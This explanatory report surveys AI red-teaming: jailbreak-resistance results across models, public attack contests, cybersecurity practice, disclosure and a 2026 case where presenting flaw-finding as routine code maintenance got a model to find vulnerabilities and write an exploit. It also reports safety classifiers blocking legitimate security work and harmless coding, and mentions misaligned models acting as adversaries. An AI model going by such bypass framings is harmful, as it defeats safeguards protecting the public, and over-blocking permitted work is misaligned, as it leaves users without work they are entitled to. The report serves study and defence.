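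OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks, and had staff and outsiders test it. Retesting old attacks would have caught the reused DeepSeek jailbreak. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra also gave safer replies than Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and refused fewer harmless requests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists changes in automated safety scores but says they are "not human evaluation or red teaming", so readers can't use them to check FAR.AI's result.

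### Public contests

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs contests on a website called the Arena. Participants try to make AI models break their rules, and the company pays prizes for successful attacks.

Gray Swan's first contest began in September 2024, and its most successful attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that contestants found it relatively easy to jailbreak models from every company. They often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

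Fredrikson says that developers have since made their models much harder to break, and that fewer people now have the skills to attack them. This fits the UK institute's findings, but his company, Gray Swan, sells testing to some of these developers.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new challenges each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Kahn's article appeared on the opening day, so it reports no results. The contest concerned indirect prompt injection against agents, so its results will be weak evidence of whether a user can jailbreak the same models.

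### Why the results differ

There is only weak evidence that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from another Gray Swan contest. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work each company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it protects most strongly.

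Companies have also protected some subjects before others. A classifier for biological weapons doesn't stop requests for malicious software, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block than one with many, like cybersecurity. Biology was Grok 4.5's strongest subject on FAR.AI's leaderboard and the area where the UK institute found the greatest progress.

The type of attack can change the result as much as the model does. In 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations of several messages. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 2% of the time with single messages and 11% in conversations. For GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from about 3% to 25%, and for Gemini 3 Pro it rose by more than 54 percentage points. But all three of Amazon's Nova models were easier to attack with single messages, so a test that uses only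 one type of attack could rank the models wrongly.

A model's resistance can also depend on its settings. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks in conversations with one version of Grok 4.1 was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on, which has the model work through a problem before it replies. Two testers using different settings could therefore reach very different conclusions about nominally the same model.

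### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparison between companies is within FAR.AI's leaderboard, because the testers used the same attacks, requests and judge throughout. However, they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the other three models. They also first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, but ran Gemini and Grok at their highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have favoured Gemini and Grok. The gap between no universal jailbreaks and hundreds is far too large for the judge to explain. In August 2026 another security company, F5 (2026), independently ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

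Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on the leaderboard, so their scores don't show whether Fable 5 is safer. A harder test might reveal a difference.

FAR.AI's two studies also don't show exactly how many times weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro is than Grok 4.5, because they use different measures. The DeepSeek figures are the shares of requests that three chosen attacks got the model to answer, while the leaderboard counts how many of 1,500 attacks passed a threshold. Still, there is good reason not to treat closed weights as a guarantee of resistance, since FAR.AI found that closed models can also be cheap to break, and results varied among closed models in Scale's September test.

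A company can fairly compare its old and new models by running the same test on both, as OpenAI did with Sol and Astra. The results are better evidence of whether resistance improved than of how much risk remains, because the developer knows its own test and may have trained the new model on similar attacks. Astra's 91.5% is not comparable with a figure from Anthropic's card, since the two companies used different requests and attacks.

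Results also go out of date quickly. By mid-October 2026, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had successors. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a security vendor's guide, Gemini 4 Argon became generally available to developers on 13 October with added real-time screening. The screening could close some of the gaps FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a new test with the same attacks would show how many.

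## Which parts of cybersecurity practice carried over, and which did not?

AI researchers adopted the attack stage of cybersecurity exercises but wrote much less about planning, scanning and reporting. The main evidence is *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The review compares the stages of an exercise covered in 99 papers on red-teaming AI with those covered in 69 papers on red-teaming computer networks.

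Six of the seven reviewers also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, where Sinha and colleagues summarise the result. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the network papers did. No AI paper reported any of these four stages:

- pre-engagement, when the two sides agree on goals and rules
- scanning for machines and services that an attacker could reach
- vulnerability analysis, or working out which flaws are worth exploiting
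- cyber exploitation, or breaking in through ordinary software

According to *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review by the security vendor Adversa AI, researchers in 93 of the 99 AI papers attacked only by sending prompts directly to the model. About 5% of the papers covered the databases that some models search before they answer, 1% covered training data, and none covered the infrastructure that runs the model. Only eight papers reported responsible disclosure of a flaw.

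### What a count of papers can show

The reviewers counted papers, not exercises, though Adversa AI treats these figures as a description of how AI red teams work. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model and invents a new jailbreak has no client to agree rules with and no network to scan. Companies that run full exercises often keep them private, and a consultant who broke into a bank's network through its chatbot would probably not be free to write a paper about it.

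If the 99 papers were a random sample of the AI literature, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of papers in that literature cover scanning. We still could not estimate the share of company exercises that include it, because nobody sampled the exercises.

At least one company's red team exploits flaws in ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems. Their video-processing case involved an outdated component, which SiliconANGLE (2025) identifies as FFmpeg, a common video program. A flaw in it allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) advises AI red teams to keep looking for such familiar problems alongside the new ones.

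Little research has looked directly at red-teaming inside companies. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming in organisations that develop generative AI, notes that earlier work concentrated on the models and had not fully examined how specialists, red-teamers, users and automated tools work together in a workplace.

The count still indicates what researchers study and what newcomers can learn from them. Someone who learned red-teaming only from those 99 papers would know many ways to word a prompt but nothing about how to agree on the scope of a test. OWASP's 2026 manual, which starts with planning and reconnaissance, fills part of that gap, though it recommends practices rather than recording what teams do.

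### A branch of cybersecurity or a separate field?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". They mean that it should be a branch of the older practice, with the same basic methods and some extra expertise.

Their main argument is that attackers go for whichever part of a system is weakest. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside layers of ordinary software, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, imitates an attacker poorly. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, the furniture shop's lookup tool might have been harmless when only staff could use it, but begun to leak information when the shop connected it to a chatbot.

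They also think extending existing cybersecurity practice would be cheaper and faster than starting again. Network red teams have rules of engagement, methods for building threat models, and disclosure procedures. They share large toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which let a tester use many programs together. The profession has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing, and internet-connected household devices.

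Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should start by writing down a specific threat model and stick to it. The team should build profiles of likely attackers from evidence about real attacks, update them often, and focus on high-risk flaws that are likely to be exploited. They criticize AI red teams for often leaving the attacker undefined, or pursuing a slightly higher success rate without asking what harm would follow.

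This criticism fits academic papers better than companies' most careful exercises. Anthropic's biosecurity work in 2023 started with what a malicious person might try to do, and Microsoft's red team names an actor for each attack. Developers also have an advantage over academics because they can study how people misuse their products.

In 2025 Sinha and colleagues found that most AI red-teaming tools were research code that nobody regularly maintained. That is less true now that Garak and PyRIT get regular updates, but a tester who relies on prompts alone will still miss a flaw in the software around the model. CSET makes a similar point about a red team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they could make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to talk its way in. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test may give the bank a false sense of security.

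The opposing view is that AI systems are a different kind of thing from other software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that a panel of practitioners distinguished AI red-teaming, which targets a model's behaviour and decisions, from traditional red-teaming, which targets networks, software and infrastructure. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, traditional red-teaming is "not adequate for AI", which needs a broader range of techniques and skills. Some who hold this view want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field.

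Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a flaw is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". They accept that models fail in ways that are hard to predict and explain, so they want network red teams to learn randomised testing and methods for finding rare failures. They also recommend psychologists to assess psychological harm, and virologists or chemists to assess whether models help with weapons.

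Their reply is convincing for a product like the shop's chatbot, or for an agent that can use other software. It is weaker when the user wants dangerous text from the model, because that user is after the answer itself rather than a way into the company's systems. A network specialist can help plan and report such a test, but a virologist is more likely to recognise a dangerous answer.

The usual division between attacker and target doesn't always hold for AI, because a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, would itself be the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, such as an employee who abuses legitimate access. Network red teams have some relevant experience from playing disgruntled employees, but a person playing a model may not make the same mistakes a model would.

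### The missing blue team

The debate about merging the two fields has focused on attackers, but network exercises also test defenders. When CISA ran exercises against a water utility and a government organisation, the most important difference was that only one group of defenders responded to its alarms.

People defend language models too, and Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch attackers who get past its other safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

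Those hours are evidence of how hard the model is to jailbreak. The statement gives no figures for the monitoring, such as how long an attacker could work before Anthropic noticed. A developer could measure this by having a red team attack the live product without telling the monitoring staff, and recording when the staff flag the red team's accounts. The developer would need trusted agents who know about the test, as CISA does, to stop the staff from reporting a tester to the police.

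Tests before release can't easily do this, because account monitoring may not be running yet. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity testers, for example, used an interface without the monitoring on its public products. A developer that relies on catching attackers should therefore repeat the exercise after release.

### Stress tests and security theatre

CSET questions whether prompting a model counts as red-teaming. After the 2023 contest at DEF CON, it noted that some experts considered prompt attacks closer to boundary or stress testing. A network red team tries to copy a real attack, so its choices depend on who the attacker is supposed to be, whereas a stress tester only has to find what makes the system fail.

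Some AI red-team tests resemble stress tests more than imitations of an attacker. In one, FAR.AI's program tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak components. The comparison to a stress test fits less well when an expert at the UK AI Security Institute spends seven hours on one system, adapting each attempt to the last refusal. Both tests use only prompts, but they differ in whether the tester behaves as a particular kind of attacker would.

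After the 2024 contest, CSET argued that prompt-based and traditional red-teaming need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other. This is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' view, since one team could include people who do each. But a company that has paid for only one kind of red-teaming should say which kind it was.

If much of AI red-teaming is stress testing, it could borrow more from that field. In 2025 CSET published recommendations from a workshop whose participants agreed that AI red-teaming had no established best practices. The publication suggests always testing a version of the model without safeguards alongside the guarded version, so that testers can see what the safeguards contribute. Testers could also measure how many characters or words they have to change in a prompt before it gets past each version. Another suggestion is to define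 the few things a model may do and test whether it stays within them, instead of listing everything it mustn't do. That would suit a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as one for a furniture shop, better than a general-purpose one.

Feffer and colleagues ask in the title of their 2024 survey whether AI red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The question arises because policy discussions and company announcements mention red-teaming so often, yet its meaning remains unclear. They treat red-teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model, and propose questions that an organisation should settle when planning an exercise.

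The best way to judge a red-team exercise is to look at what changed because of it. Microsoft updated and isolated the faulty video component, and OpenAI built safeguards after testers heard GPT-4o imitate their voices, so neither exercise was just for show. When a company announces "extensive red-teaming" without describing the testers, their access or the resulting changes, the public can't tell whether the exercise was just for show.

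Companies have reasons to withhold details, since a full account could, as CSET acknowledges, expose proprietary data or help attackers. CSET's workshop participants still wanted more openness, at least enough for outsiders to assess how a company ran an exercise. CSET also considers making developers liable for harm from their models, which could encourage better testing. But it is difficult to put a value on the harm from a model's output, and a liable company might become more secretive.

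Copying cybersecurity practice does not prevent organisations from adopting measures that only appear to improve security. In CISA's three-month case, the organisation had responded to an earlier tester's finding with a filter that blocked nothing.

### Whose harm counts?

Companies usually hire network red teams to protect themselves, and Sinha and colleagues note that the traditional practice is mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. When a language model gives bad advice to a distressed teenager or helps someone harass a neighbour, the victim is outside the company. The company still chooses the testers and the harms they look for.

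Some critics therefore want red-teaming to cover much more than the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Majumdar and colleagues, proposes that testers both attack the model (the "micro" level) and examine the whole system throughout its development (the "macro" level). The paper recommends that teams with varied expertise look for risks that arise when technical and social factors combine. For example, such a team might ask whether clinic staff will stop checking a chatbot's summaries once they get used to them, which jailbreaking the chatbot would not reveal.

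*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the research organisation Data & Society, calls for the public to take part in red-teaming, both because people who try to break a model learn how such systems fail and so that communities can have their own concerns tested. It draws attention to the power imbalance between the companies that build AI systems and the people who live with them, and argues for critical thinking that goes beyond technical stress tests.

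Involving the public addresses harm to people outside the company better than anything in traditional red-teaming. A company may not know which words are insulting in a particular town, or may consider the harm too small to test. But members of the public can't judge some technical harms, such as the bomb-making instructions that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers requested. It would make more sense for the public to help choose which harms to test and for specialists to assess the technical ones.

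The broader approach also has a practical drawback. Rules of engagement set limits so that a team knows when it has finished, but a team asked to study a model's whole effect on society has no obvious place to stop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* keeps the model-level work as a separate task, so a developer can still finish and repeat it while the wider questions stay open.

### If the same answer is a web search away

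One objection to jailbreak research is that a forbidden answer does little harm if anyone can find it with a search engine. Sinha and colleagues report this criticism as an example of weak threat modelling in the field. Many researchers don't consider how else an attacker could get the same content, although a real attacker would take the easiest route.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for the objection. Reviewers first score the "capability gain" by comparing the jailbreak with what attackers already have, including scanners, public attack toolkits and other available models. If the gain is zero, they stop there and record the finding as informational, even if the jailbreak is easy to use and works on many tasks. They also give a lower score for gain if only some of the model's answers work and only an expert can pick them out.

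So the objection can be decisive for a particular finding. If a model recites a paragraph from a public encyclopedia, that is evidence that its refusals are unreliable, but it doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

It is much less persuasive as a general argument. A search engine returns pages that the user has to find, understand and combine, whereas a model can put the steps in order, answer follow-up questions and correct the user's mistakes. CSET points out that how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. An explanation that an expert already knows might save a beginner weeks. Anthropic's scale gives less weight to jailbreaks that help only novices, which is debatable because there are many more novices than experts.

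Some jailbreaks produce something other than information. If an attacker gets an agent to break into a computer, the harm comes from the agent's actions, which a web page can't perform. Abusive messages written for one victim aren't available from a search engine either.

Counting other companies' models among the attacker's existing tools creates another problem. Suppose three developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each could say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because the other two would give the same answer. All three would be right, yet together they would have made the answer available. The comparison can help a developer decide how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but it is a poor reason for an industry to neglect safeguards.

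Researchers could test the objection by giving two similar groups the same task, one with a search engine and the other with both a search engine and a jailbroken model. If both groups did equally well, the jailbreak would matter little for that task. Such trials are expensive, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to finish building a weapon. But a red team can at least search for the content before reporting a jailbreak, and describe what the model added.

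### Permission to test

A network red team has written permission from someone with authority over the target, but an independent researcher who tests a commercial chatbot normally has only the terms that every customer accepts. Those terms can forbid the test. If a usage policy bans requests for malicious software, a researcher who checks whether the model will write some breaks the policy, even if they plan to report the result and delete the program.

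Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading providers often give no protection to good-faith security research. A provider could close a researcher's account, and the researcher might also fear a lawsuit. This discourages the people most likely to tell the provider about a problem, while someone who intends to misuse the model has little reason to care about the policy.

Sinha and colleagues cite a remedy proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. AI developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts for doing the research.

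Model providers have difficulty telling who is acting in good faith. CISA's trusted agents know in advance who the red team is, but a provider with millions of customers may first see a tester as an account that keeps asking about explosives. Anyone the provider catches could claim to be a researcher, so a promise to protect researchers needs conditions the provider can check, such as registering beforehand or reporting a flaw within a set time.

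Sinha and colleagues set out what each side should owe the other, based on cybersecurity practice.

| Subject | The organisation's duties | The red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it needs | Advise from experience, then follow the agreed rules and threat model |
| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testers through reward programmes and exemptions for research | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
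| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a delay | Report flaws as the policy requires |
| Follow-up | Decide who will coordinate disclosure, and keep the team informed | Coordinate it if responsible, and otherwise ask about progress |

Independent researchers often have no agreement covering anything in these rows. Staff and invited experts are better covered, which is one reason so much AI red-teaming happens at the developer's invitation, with the developer choosing who tests the model.

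Models have the same difficulty recognising permission. Anthropic listed penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty hunting among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. It acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily, and that its legitimacy depends on who does it and under what authority. A classifier can't verify that authority from the request. Anthropic planned to keep blocking such work until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Fable 5's classifiers could therefore block a red team that has its client's written permission, just as they would block criminals.

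### Bounties and shared flaw reports

Software companies often give permission in advance through a bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and rewards valid reports. The programme's rules work like standing rules of engagement, specifying what people may attack and how to report flaws.

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive reports of flaws. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model for review. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak.

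The programme gives researchers somewhere to report a cybersecurity jailbreak, but it covers only one subject and one model. Someone who finds that a chatbot encourages eating disorders, or that one trick works on five companies' models, needs somewhere else to report it.

According to Sinha and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract training data from a model, which can expose text that the developer never meant to publish. They told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

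Coordinated disclosure handles a flaw in one product fairly well because the finder knows which company to tell. Finders and companies have also used it for flaws in shared code, where many companies have to install the same fix. But two language models can share a weakness without sharing code, simply because their developers trained them in similar ways. The finder may not know which other models to test, and may lack permission to test them. A patch from OpenAI would also do little for Google unless Google learned what the problem was.

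*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) later addressed this by proposing standard reports for AI flaws, programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone they affect. With such a system, Nasr and colleagues could have sent one report that reached Google as well as OpenAI.

Sinha and colleagues link the call for a separate AI reporting centre to the view that AI is fundamentally different from other software. But such a centre would itself imitate a cybersecurity institution, which limits the disagreement. Staff at an existing cybersecurity centre already know how to keep reports confidential and persuade slow companies to respond. To handle AI reports, the centre would need new staff who could judge a report about discrimination or biological weapons, and new procedures for flaws that developers can't patch.

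Neither arrangement would work unless researchers report what they find. Only eight of the 99 papers mention responsible disclosure, which suggests that many researchers don't report their findings, though some may have told developers without saying so in print. Others may have tested only open-weight models, whose developers can't repair the copies already in use. Developers also have to act on the reports, and they can't do that consistently without a way to decide which are urgent.

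### The jailbreak report behind the June 2026 order

In June 2026, export controls barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately. Anthropic said that day that the government had not explained the security concern in the order and had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

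Several sides nevertheless agree that a jailbreak report prompted the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the Trump administration learned of the finding by Amazon's researchers partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. According to CyberScoop, a report from another security researcher had also alarmed officials.

The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and presented the task as routine maintenance. The model identified flaws that it had refused to look for when they asked more directly. In one case, according to Anthropic, it also wrote a program showing how to exploit a flaw.

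Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the report, agreed that the jailbreak was easy. But she argued that defenders need a model that can repair code, and that trying to block the technique would only make the model worse for them. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Officials blamed Anthropic's response. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The jailbreak started the dispute, but the loss of trust may have mattered as much as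 what the model revealed.

The case shows how much of the disclosure process was missing. Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic first and allowed time for a fix. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so we can't tell whether Amazon tried to do this. Security staff can rate the severity of an ordinary software flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but no such standard existed for jailbreaks, so the government could treat the finding as a threat to national security while Anthropic called it minor.

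Anthropic is developing a draft severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to try to fill this gap. The Amazon finding would probably score very low on it, because other models could do the same things. That score would be reasonable on the evidence, but Anthropic proposed the scale after the finding had kept its best models off the market for more than two weeks, so it has an interest in how the scale treats such cases. Anthropic does let reviewers raise the calculated severity level but never lower it, which guards against leniency.

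Moussouris turned out to be partly right about the repair, since Anthropic's new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding work.

Anthropic has since promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the safeguards built in response. This means the government will regularly receive flaw reports, alongside the company that can fix them. The promise does not set how long an outside finder should give a developer to respond before going to the government.
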